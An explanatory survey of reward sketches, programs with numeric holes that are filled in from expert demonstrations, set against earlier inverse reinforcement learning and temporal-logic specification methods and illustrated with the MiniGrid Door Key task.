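# Reward programs with open parameters learned from demonstrations

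## Rewards, demonstrations and programs with missing parts

A reward sketch is a reward function written as a computer program with some parts missing. The designer writes the program's structure, which sets out what events are rewarded or penalised, but leaves the amounts open. An algorithm then infers the amounts from recordings of an expert doing the task. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, proposed this method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They drew on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and program sketching, a technique for writing software that starts from a program with gaps.

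### The key-and-door task

Zhou and Li's running example is Door Key, a puzzle from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. A wall with a locked door divides a square grid. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square on the other side.

The *state* is the whole situation at one moment: the agent's position and direction, where the key is, and whether the door is locked. The agent sees only part of the state, a patch of at most 7 by 7 squares in front of it. At each step the agent takes an *action*. Farama's *Door Key* page lists seven: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and "done". Solving the puzzle requires all of these except drop and "done". After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions over one attempt,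 or *episode*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in every state.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write it in the standard way:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1}$$

Here $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A Markov decision process (MDP), the usual formal model of such a problem, consists of the states, actions, rewards, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and $\gamma$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

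In Door Key, the total reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and the agent reaches the goal on its twentieth. The first nineteen rewards are 0 and the last is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from the start of the episode is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.82, or about 0.68. An agent that runs out of time has a return of 0, whether it got through the door or never touched the key.

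### Why designers add rewards, and what it costs them

That last feature makes the task hard. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and until the agent stumbles on the goal, all its attempts score the same. As *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the problem, the agent gets no reward for the key or the door. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) attributes part of the difficulty to the very long sequence of actions needed to reach the rewarding state. Even after a lucky success, the agent faces what Klissarov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem of finding out which of its many decisions mattered.

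Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much this matters. They trained agents for 3,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and averaged the success rate in the last 100 episodes over ten random seeds. With the goal reward alone, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5-by-5 grid but 2.3% of the time on an 8-by-8 grid.

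A sparse reward at the goal can be enough if the goal is near. In Door Key, with three more squares on each side of the grid, PPO no longer learns to reach the goal within that budget. An agent that picks among seven actions at random has about a one in 280 million chance of producing any particular sequence of ten, but many sequences lead to the goal. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) points out that learning by random exploration is exponentially hard in the worst case, but that the worst case does not predict how the algorithms do in practice.

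The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for progress. When Wang and colleagues added hand-crafted bonuses for intermediate steps, success on the 8-by-8 grid went from 2.3% to 100%. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and Wang and colleagues say that such bonuses take domain knowledge and manual tuning. For example, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, used a version of Door Key that gives 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 1 for the goal, with further terms for distance. These values are sensible, but they don't follow from the task.

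A poorly chosen bonus can be worse than no bonus. One reward function in Wang and colleagues' experiments, written by a language model, gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps add up to as much as a goal reward of 1, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the task about 5% of the time. Bonuses designed by people can also hurt performance. In FourRooms, a maze with no key or door, agents succeeded 17.7% of the time with the hand-crafted bonuses and 27.2% without them.

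Zhou and Li give an example of rewards that look harmless individually but cause trouble in combination. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and a penalty of 0.1 for dropping it. An agent gains 0.1 each time it picks the key up and drops it again. In an episode of 100 steps, it can do this more than forty times, for a total reward of more than 4 without discounting. Picking up the key once and going on to a goal worth 1 earns only 1.2, so the best policy is to stand still and repeatedly pick up and drop the key.

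Potential-based shaping adds rewards in a way that avoids this. The designer picks a function of the state, and the agent is rewarded at every step with the discounted change in that function, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the designer still has to choose the function and its values. Rewarding novelty instead of using task-specific bonuses doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues tested random network distillation, which does this, with three different weights on the novelty bonus. On the 5-by-5 grid, a weight of 0.01 gave 100% success and a weight of 0.1 gave 14.8%. On the 8-by-8 grid, no weight gave more than 1%.

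### Working backwards from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the other end. Often a person can do a task, or knows someone who can, without being able to say what each part of it is worth. So the designer records the expert's trajectories, called *demonstrations*, and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. "Makes sense" has a definite meaning here: the expert's expected return should be at least as high as that of any other policy. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $R$ the reward function in question, the condition is

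$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi_E\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$.

The juggling example shows how a condition like this can constrain reward values even though the demonstration doesn't include any. An expert in Door Key picks up the key, opens the door and walks to the goal. If the reward were 0.2 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it, the expert would be passing up most of the available return, so the inequality would fail, which rules out those values.

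The condition also allows many different rewards. A reward of 1 at the goal can satisfy it, and so can the same reward with a little extra for the first time the agent picks up the key. Doubling every reward value doesn't affect whether the condition holds. A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies it for any expert, since all policies then have the same return. Zhou and Li note that IRL is known for having infinitely many solutions, and the methods in the field differ largely in how they choose among them. They also differ in the form of $R$. Early methods used a weighted sum of features that the designer picked by hand, and many later ones use a neural network. Zhou and Li object that people cannot interpret these networks, which makes it hard to impose a requirement such as "the agent must never gain by dropping the key".

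### Programs with holes

A program is something people can read, and there was already a way of leaving parts of one open. The general problem of program synthesis, as Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, describe its classical form, is to find a program that meets a specification in logic. They were interested in what happens when the user also supplies a template that narrows down the candidates. Solar-Lezama, in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, has the programmer supply the template as ordinary code. The programmer usually knows the general strategy and gets stuck on the details, so the programmer writes the strategy, marks the missing details as *holes*, and states what the finished program must do. A solver fills the holes. Here is his simplest example, adapted to three lines:

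```
def double(x):
    y = x * ??
    assert y == x + x
```

The double question mark is a hole for a whole number, and the last line is the specification. The solver has to find one constant that makes the assertion true for every input, and the answer is 2.

It does this in a loop, using a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Suppose the solver starts with the single input 0. Any constant satisfies the assertion there, so it might propose 7. A second component, the validator, then searches for an input on which 7 fails and finds 1, because 7 × 1 is not 1 + 1. Now the solver needs a constant that works for both 0 and 1. Only 2 does, and the validator finds no input on which it fails. The method assumes that a few well-chosen inputs will determine the answer, and *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013) reports that for most sketches they do. In a sketch of the AES encryption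 cipher, the solver found more than 1,024 integer constants after trying 600 candidates. The validator checks only inputs up to a certain size, so the answer is not guaranteed to be correct for larger ones.

Besides standing for a number in a formula, a hole can select between two statements. Solar-Lezama uses three such holes to find the right order of assignments for swapping two variables without a third. In *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026), the holes are filled with whole expressions. In one example, a function that inserts a number into a list, the solver has to supply the test that decides what the function does next.

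The solver cannot find a solution outside the sketch. Solar-Lezama found that programmers easily forget to include an option that the solution needs, and then have trouble finding the mistake because a partial program is harder to debug than a complete one. They do at least know that there is a mistake, because no way of filling the holes satisfies the specification.

### From examples to demonstrations

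In *programming by example*, a user who has no general specification supplies some inputs and their outputs, and the system looks for a program that reproduces them. The pairs (3, 6) and (5, 10) would be enough to fill the hole in `double`. Sketching already uses a similar step. *TerpreT* (2016) describes the sketch solver as first computing the unknowns from a finite set of input-output examples, then checking the result against the full specification.

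Zhou and Li named their method after programming by example, but their expert provides only the input half of each example. A reward program takes a trajectory and returns a list of rewards, one for each step. A demonstration gives the trajectory, such as picking up a key and opening a door, but not the rewards for those steps. Zhou and Li instead assume that the expert's policy is optimal under *some* way of filling the program's holes, and the algorithm has to find out which.

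This means each candidate takes much more computation to check. To test the constant 7 in `double`, the solver runs one line of code and compares two numbers. To test a set of rewards against a demonstration, an algorithm needs some information about how else an agent could have behaved and whether it would have collected more reward. In the worst case, that means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for every candidate. There is also no assertion at the end of the program to fail, so if the sketch leaves out something the expert cares about, an algorithm that looks for the best fit will still return numbers.

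For Door Key, a cut-down version of Zhou and Li's sketch fits in four lines:

```
when the agent reaches the goal:    pay ?1
when the agent unlocks the door:    pay ?2
when the agent picks up the key:    pay ?4
when the agent drops the key:       pay ?5
```

Every other step earns no reward. (The numbering follows the full sketch, in which ?3 concerns closing the door.) Setting ?1 to 1, ?2 to 0.4 and ?4 to 0.2 gives the event bonuses that St-Arnaud and colleagues chose by hand, and also setting ?5 to −0.1 brings back the juggling agent. The sketch cannot reproduce their distance terms. It has no line that measures how far the agent is from anything, so no choice of the four numbers will reward the agent for getting closer to the key.

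## Before 2021: fixed features and formula templates with free numbers

The four-line sketch for Door Key can be written as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Each line has a feature that equals 1 when its event happens and 0 otherwise, and the holes ?1, ?2, ?4 and ?5 are the weights. Researchers were inferring such weights from demonstrations long before the term "holes" was applied to them.

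### Weighted sums of features

Ng and Russell posed the problem of deriving a reward from behaviour in 2000. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver trades off the distance to other cars, speed, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down the right weights. So they assumed a reward of the form

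$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s),$$

where the designer picks the features $\phi_i$, each with values between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_i$ are unknown. Because the reward is a sum, the weights can be moved outside the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

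The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the *feature expectations*, the discounted amount of each feature that a policy collects on average. Suppose an agent's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any weight vector of length at most 1,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

An agent that matches the expert's feature averages does about as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. For example, suppose the two features in Door Key are picking up the key and dropping it, and there is no discounting. If the expert averages 1.00 pick-ups and 0.10 drops per episode and the agent averages 0.97 and 0.14, the distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Their returns then differ by at most 0.05 under any weight vector of length 1 or less.

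To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the largest margin. It then solves the reinforcement learning problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to its collection, and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far. It stops when the largest margin is at most ε. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

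The guarantee covers only behaviour. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, which is a drawback for a designer who wants to read the weights or reuse them elsewhere. With four features, a discount factor of 0.99, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 1 on a return that can reach 100, the worst-case number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee is about 400,000, though fewer may be enough in practice.

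### Choosing one answer by maximum entropy

Many weight vectors make the same behaviour optimal, and many mixtures of behaviour have the same feature expectations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, among those that match the expert's average feature counts.

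The rule determines the form of the distribution. Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature counts of a trajectory $\zeta$, and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the feature constraint and $\lambda$ for the other, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

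$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

The multipliers $\theta$ turn out to be the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e$ times likelier. This form holds when actions have certain outcomes; for random outcomes Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation. To fit the weights, they maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

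$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. It reaches zero exactly when the two match.

Here is the calculation for the two key features, in a toy version of Door Key where only three trajectories are possible and the expert sometimes slips up:

| Trajectory | Pick-ups | Drops | Demonstrations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
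| Take the key, go to the goal | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the key, drop it, take it again, go to the goal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Never touch the key | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expert's average is 1.0 pick-ups and 0.1 drops. With both weights at 0, each trajectory has a probability of 1/3, so the expected counts are 1.0 pick-ups and 0.33 drops. The gradient is (0, −0.23), so the first step only lowers the weight for dropping. That makes the second trajectory less likely, so the expected number of pick-ups falls below 1 and the next step raises the weight for picking up. The weights converge to ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for a pick-up and −2 ln 8 ≈ −4.16 for a drop, which give the three trajectories probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Juggling the key now lowers the total reward by 2.08 each time it is dropped and picked up again.

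With three trajectories, matching the expert's average features is enough to fix the probabilities. With a fourth that drops the key twice (three pick-ups, two drops), several sets of probabilities match those averages, including 80%, 10%, 10% and 0%, and 85%, 0%, 10% and 5%. The entropy rule is then needed to choose among them. If the expert never slipped and all ten demonstrations followed the first trajectory, no finite weights would match them, and the fit would increase the weights without limit unless something constrained them.

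Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gains are modest, but the fitted reward is easy to read. Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights into seconds, which gave, for instance, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment.

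In a weighted sum of features, only the weights can be learned. Suppose a designer wants to penalise closing the door from the third time onwards, but isn't sure that three is the right number. The designer can define a feature for "the door has just closed for at least the third time" and learn its weight, but the number three stays fixed. The state would also have to include a count of earlier closings, because the features depend only on the current state and action. If the designer leaves out a relevant feature, the weights on other features change to compensate. The toy example has no feature for the goal, so an agent that takes the key and stands still gets the same reward as one that also reaches the goal.

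### From conjunctions to neural networks

Weighted sums also fail when only a combination of features should be rewarded. Suppose the agent should earn 1 for facing the door while holding the key, and nothing for either alone. With one feature for each condition, both weights have to be 0, so the combination also earns 0. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2010) presents an algorithm that builds the missing feature. It starts from a large collection of simple features and joins those relevant to the expert's behaviour with logical "and". It returns the constructed features along with the reward, so the reward can be used in any new environment where the simple features make sense.

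A person can still inspect the resulting reward, but only some rewards have this form. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes them as a limited set of non-linear rewards. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011) went further and learned a non-linear function of the given features, along with how much each feature matters to the expert.

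Later methods handed the whole function to a neural network. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two models against each other. A *discriminator* $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action come from the expert, and the agent's policy $\pi_A$ tries to produce trajectories that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert's. In the form that Zhou and Li give, the discriminator maximises

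$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \log D(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_t \log\big(1 - D(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to minimise it.

GAIL's aim is a policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) got a reward out of the same contest by building the discriminator around a network $f$:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi_A(a \mid s)}.$$

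Suppose the expert and the agent visit a state equally often, and the expert takes a given action there with probability $\pi_E$ and the agent with probability $\pi_A$. The expert then accounts for a fraction $\pi_E/(\pi_E + \pi_A)$ of the recorded instances of that action. The best discriminator outputs this fraction, which requires $\exp f = \pi_E$, or $f = \log \pi_E$. If the expert unlocks the door 90% of the time and the agent 30%, then $D$ is 0.75 and $f$ is ln 0.9, about −0.11. Once the agent also reaches 90%, $D$ drops to 0.5, but $f$ does not change.

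This $f$ works as a reward, at least for an agent that also gets a bonus for the entropy of its policy. In each state, the agent's reward plus bonus is the average of $\log \pi_E - \log \pi$ over its own actions. That average is never above 0 and equals 0 only if the agent acts exactly like the expert, so copying the expert is optimal. Zhou and Li reuse this discriminator in both of their algorithms for filling holes.

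The drawback is that the numbers now measure how often the expert takes an action rather than its value to the task. If the expert picks up the key in 90% of the situations where that is possible, the reward for it is −0.11, the same as for unlocking the door. An action the expert takes 1% of the time gets −4.6. A designer also can't constrain the reward for dropping the key directly, because the network has no separate number for it.

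### Rules about the whole trajectory

Other researchers kept the structure readable by replacing the sum with a logical formula. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that moves on a grid and must reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. If the robot has stepped in blue water, it must cross a brown drying tile before it charges, so whether charging is good depends on where the robot has been.

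They first showed that a learned sum can fail even without the water rule. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on the demonstrations, and with a discount factor of 0.69 the resulting reward led the robot around the lava to a charger. When they removed one charging tile, the best route under the same reward went through the lava. This is a single constructed case, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

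Their alternative is a *specification*, a condition on the whole trajectory that is worth 1 if the trajectory meets it and 0 otherwise. To choose among candidates, they compare the share of demonstrations that meet a condition, $p_E$, with the probability that random actions would meet it, $p_0$. If $p_E$ is below $p_0$, they rule the candidate out. Otherwise, with $N$ demonstrations, its probability is roughly proportional to

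$$\exp\Big(N\Big[p_E \ln\frac{p_E}{p_0} + (1-p_E)\ln\frac{1-p_E}{1-p_0}\Big]\Big).$$

When all five demonstrations meet a condition, this score equals $(1/p_0)^5$. A condition that random actions meet half the time scores 32, and one that they meet 10% of the time scores 100,000. A condition that every trajectory meets scores 1. Conditions that the expert meets but random actions rarely meet therefore score highest.

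In the experiment, the robot already knew that it had to charge and avoid lava, and five demonstrations had to convey the water rule. A small grammar generated 930 candidates. Computing $p_0$ is the slow part, but a stricter formula always has a $p_0$ at least as low as a looser one, so the algorithm could skip any formula looser than another that fits the same number of demonstrations. It computed $p_0$ for 172 candidates, took about 95 seconds and found the right rule:

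$$H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\; S\; \text{brown})\big)$$

Here $H$ stands for "at every step so far", $P$ for "at some step so far" and $S$ for "since". The formula means that whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has been on brown since it was last on blue. The robot can add this rule to the old ones with a logical "and", without deciding how much weight to give each.

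*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) cut the running time of a related method from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) searched an infinite space of automata instead of a short list of candidates, and identified a task from one or two demonstrations.

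### Formulas with free numbers

Unlike the water rule, many practical requirements contain numbers, such as "within $T$ steps, come within distance $d$ of the goal". A *parametric* formula fixes the wording of such a requirement and leaves $T$ and $d$ open, like the holes in a sketch.

Fitting the deadline is simple if $d$ is 0. Suppose three successful attempts reach the goal after 14, 17 and 20 steps. Then $T$ has to be at least 20, but 1,000 would fit just as well. A failed attempt that arrived after 30 steps would cap $T$ at 29. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) write in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that most methods need such negative examples, and object that it can be unsafe to ask someone to demonstrate a robot crashing. TeLEx, a method by Jha and colleagues, uses only successes and picks the values that fit them most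 tightly, which here gives $T = 20$. The same applies to thresholds. If the highest speeds in three safe drives were 60, 70 and 75, the tightest speed limit is 75.

With two free numbers, "tightest" can be ambiguous. For example, an agent walking steadily towards the goal might be 3 squares away after 10 steps, 1 away after 15 and there after 20. The pairs (10, 3), (15, 1) and (20, 0) are all tight, since lowering one number means raising the other. Chou and colleagues saw this when they ran TeLEx on a small planning problem where the path had to visit an unknown rectangle, and different runs gave different rectangles.

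They got a unique answer by assuming that the demonstrator is also trying to keep some cost low, such as the length of the path. Imagine a path that could run straight along the ground but rises to a height of 2 before coming down again. A lower path would be shorter, so something must have required that height, and the region to be visited must begin at 2. The general version of this argument uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem. If $c$ is the cost and $g(x,\theta) \le 0$ says that the point $x$ lies in a region with unknown boundaries $\theta$, the core of them is

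$$\nabla c(x) + \lambda \nabla g(x,\theta) = 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(x,\theta) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Wherever the demonstrator could have lowered the cost by moving, the first equation requires $\lambda$ to be positive. The second equation then requires $g(x,\theta) = 0$, so the boundary of the region passes through that point. A solver searches for boundaries that satisfy these conditions for every demonstration. On the small problem, this recovered the rectangle exactly.

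Chou and colleagues also learned the formula's structure along with its numbers, using a loop that resembles the one in program sketching. The algorithm proposes a short formula and boundaries that fit the demonstrations, then searches for a trajectory that satisfies the formula at a clearly lower cost than the demonstrator's. If it finds one, the formula must be missing a requirement, because Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator would otherwise have taken the lower-cost route. The algorithm records that trajectory as a violation and tries again, allowing longer formulas when no short one works. Without the assumption about cost, a formula that is always true would fit every demonstration.

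The test used a simulated robot arm that had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer without tilting it. Given two human demonstrations in virtual reality, the algorithm first proposed two formulas that allowed the arm to reach the cup before the button, and then the correct one. Each of the three rounds took 30 minutes. Learning the numbers was easy here because the algorithm started with estimates of the regions and could change them only slightly.

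A harder test of the numbers used a simulated quadrotor that had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. With one demonstration, the algorithm confused the building with a region to visit. With two, it found the right formula. With four, it also recovered all the boundaries and the weights in the cost function, in 44 minutes. The true weights were all 1, the top of the algorithm's allowed range of 0.1 to 1. In both tests the time windows covered the whole demonstration, so the method fitted places and costs but no deadlines.

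Formulas can express order and memory, which weighted sums handle badly, but a trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't. A formula can't assign 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door. The cost function of Chou and colleagues ranks the trajectories that succeed but gives no partial credit to those that fail. This does little harm when a planner has a model of the robot, as theirs does. For an agent learning by trial and error, a reward of 1 for satisfying the whole formula is as sparse as Door Key's reward for reaching the goal. Zhou and Li similarly criticize many logic-based rewards for giving a meaningful amount only when the task is finished.

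### Hand-set numbers as evidence

All of these methods infer numbers from what an expert did. Sometimes a designer has already written a reward, and the question is how far to trust it. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which, as Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, describe it, infers a true reward from a proxy. The proxy is the reward the designer wrote, and it plays the part that demonstrations play in IRL. By Bayes' rule,

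$$P(\text{true reward} \mid \text{proxy}) \;\propto\; P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true reward}) \times P(\text{true reward}).$$

The first factor on the right is high if the proxy leads to behaviour that earns a high true reward in the environment the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer sets rewards for the key, the door and the goal on a grid that has no lava, and leaves the weight for lava at 0. An agent trained on that grid behaves the same whether the true weight for lava is 0 or −10, so the written 0 isn't evidence for either value. If the agent later moves to a grid with lava, it should treat that weight as unknown and avoid the lava. The numbers for the key do count as evidence, because they affected behaviour on the original grid.

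The inference assumes that the designer chose numbers that work in that original environment. If the designer wrote 0.2 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it, and never noticed the juggling, the method would treat those numbers as evidence that juggling is acceptable. Zhou and Li note that inverse reward design also keeps the reward linear in its features. It can re-estimate the penalty for dropping the key, but it cannot make that penalty depend on whether the agent has already unlocked the door unless the designer supplied a feature for it.

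## 2021: the reward sketch, its holes and its constraints

A reward program can use the whole trajectory, so it can make the penalty for dropping the key depend on whether the agent has unlocked the door. Zhou and Li built their 2021 method on this ability. A sketch can assign fixed rewards to events, count past events and test conditions on them.

### The grammar

Zhou and Li define a sketch $e$ with two rules:

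$$e ::= u \;\mid\; g(e_1, \ldots, e_n) \ \text{ with } g \in G, \qquad\quad u ::= \text{const} \;\mid\; ?_{id} \;\mid\; x$$

The vertical bar means "or". A sketch is either a single term $u$ or a function $g$ applied to smaller sketches. A term is a constant, a numbered hole or the input $x$, which stands for the trajectory. Here is a small sketch that follows these rules and sets the reward for closing the door:

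```
if( greater( plus( times( closings(x), ?3 ), ?2 ), 0 ), ?3, 0 )
```

The function `closings` counts how many times the agent has closed the door. The sketch multiplies that count by ?3, adds ?2 and compares the result with 0. If the result is greater than 0, the reward is ?3. Otherwise it is 0. All five functions in the example belong to $G$, a set the designer assembles for the task. $G$ limits what a sketch can express far more than the grammar does, because someone has to write a function such as `closings` before a sketch can use it.

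Running a sketch on a recorded trajectory replaces $x$ with that trajectory and leaves the holes open. If the agent has closed the door twice, the example turns into "?3 if 2 × ?3 + ?2 > 0, otherwise 0". To complete the program, an algorithm takes a hole assignment $h$ from a set $H$ of possible ones and writes its values in place of the holes. The notation for the result is $e[h/?_e]$, where $?_e$ is the list of holes in $e$. The set of all programs that the sketch can become is

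$$L = \{\, e[h/?_e] \;:\; h \in H \,\}.$$

With ?2 = 0.4 and ?3 = −0.1, the example gives a reward of −0.1 because 2 × (−0.1) + 0.4 = 0.2, which is greater than 0. Zhou and Li add to the grammar the requirement that a complete program accept a list of state-action pairs and return a list of real numbers of the same length.

These definitions allow a hole to stand for something other than a number. A line could read "give a reward of 0.2 when ?6 happens", where ?6 is the name of an event, much as a hole in ordinary program sketching can select between two statements. But in Zhou and Li's implementation every hole is an unknown real number, so the designer decides which events count and which parts of the past matter, and the demonstrations affect only the reward amounts.

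### The Door Key sketch, line by line

The full sketch for Door Key has five holes. Put into words, it looks like this:

```
for each step, check what has just happened:
  the agent reached the goal:    pay ?1
  the agent unlocked the door:   pay ?2
  the agent closed the door:     pay ?3 if closings × ?3 + ?2 > 0, else 0
  the agent picked up the key:   pay ?4 if it has not yet unlocked the door, else 0
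  the agent dropped the key:     pay ?5 if it has not yet unlocked the door, else 0
  anything else:                 pay 0
```

The check at the top is an event predicate, a function that returns which named event has just happened. Zhou and Li assume that a domain expert supplies the list of events. The program compares the latest event with each line in turn.

The reward for reaching the goal, ?1, is a single number, so a slow success earns as much as a fast one. Door Key's default reward shrinks with every step, but here only the discount factor makes a faster success worth more.

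?2 rewards the agent for unlocking the door, which is halfway to the goal. In their 2022 paper, Zhou and Li state in logic that the agent must get the key before unlocking the door and unlock the door before reaching the goal. They also turn the same reward into an automaton with one state for before unlocking and another for after.

?3 is a penalty for closing the door, which doesn't help, and it applies only under a condition, or *guard*, that contains two holes. The guard protects agents early in training, when they press buttons more or less at random. Suppose such an agent earns 0.4 for unlocking the door and then closes it ten times, with a penalty of 0.1 each time. Without the guard, it ends up at −0.6, which is worse than the 0 it would earn by staying away from the door. Zhou and Li warn that an agent might therefore learn to stay away. With the guard, only the first three closings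 are penalized, so the agent ends up at +0.1.

**Picking up and dropping the key.** ?4 and ?5 apply only while the door is locked, because the key has no use once it is unlocked. Solving the task doesn't require the drop action, but the sketch needs a line for it to discourage the agent from repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

Take an agent that picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, unlocks the door, drops the key and reaches the goal. Leaving out the steps in between, which earn nothing, the sketch returns

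$$(?_4,\; ?_5,\; ?_4,\; ?_2,\; 0,\; ?_1).$$

The agent drops the key twice, and only the first time costs it anything.

### A hole inside a guard

If the holes appeared only as reward amounts, the total reward of a trajectory would be a weighted sum, as in early IRL. In the last example, the total is ?1 + ?2 + 2 × ?4 + ?5, where the coefficients are event counts.

The guard on closing the door changes this. Write $n$ for the number of closings so far, including the latest. The reward for the $n$-th closing is ?3 if $n \times {?_3} + {?_2} > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that ?2 is 0.4 and the agent closes the door four times:

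| ?3 | Closings that cost something | Total with the guard | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.1 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

Doubling the penalty would double the total without the guard, but with it, doubling the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the total smaller. A penalty of 0.4 has no effect. The total also jumps from −0.38 at ?3 = −0.19, where the agent is penalized twice, to −0.2 at ?3 = −0.2, where it is penalized once. An algorithm that adjusts numbers by following a slope gets no useful signal at such a jump, which is one reason Zhou and Li's algorithms try sampled values instead.

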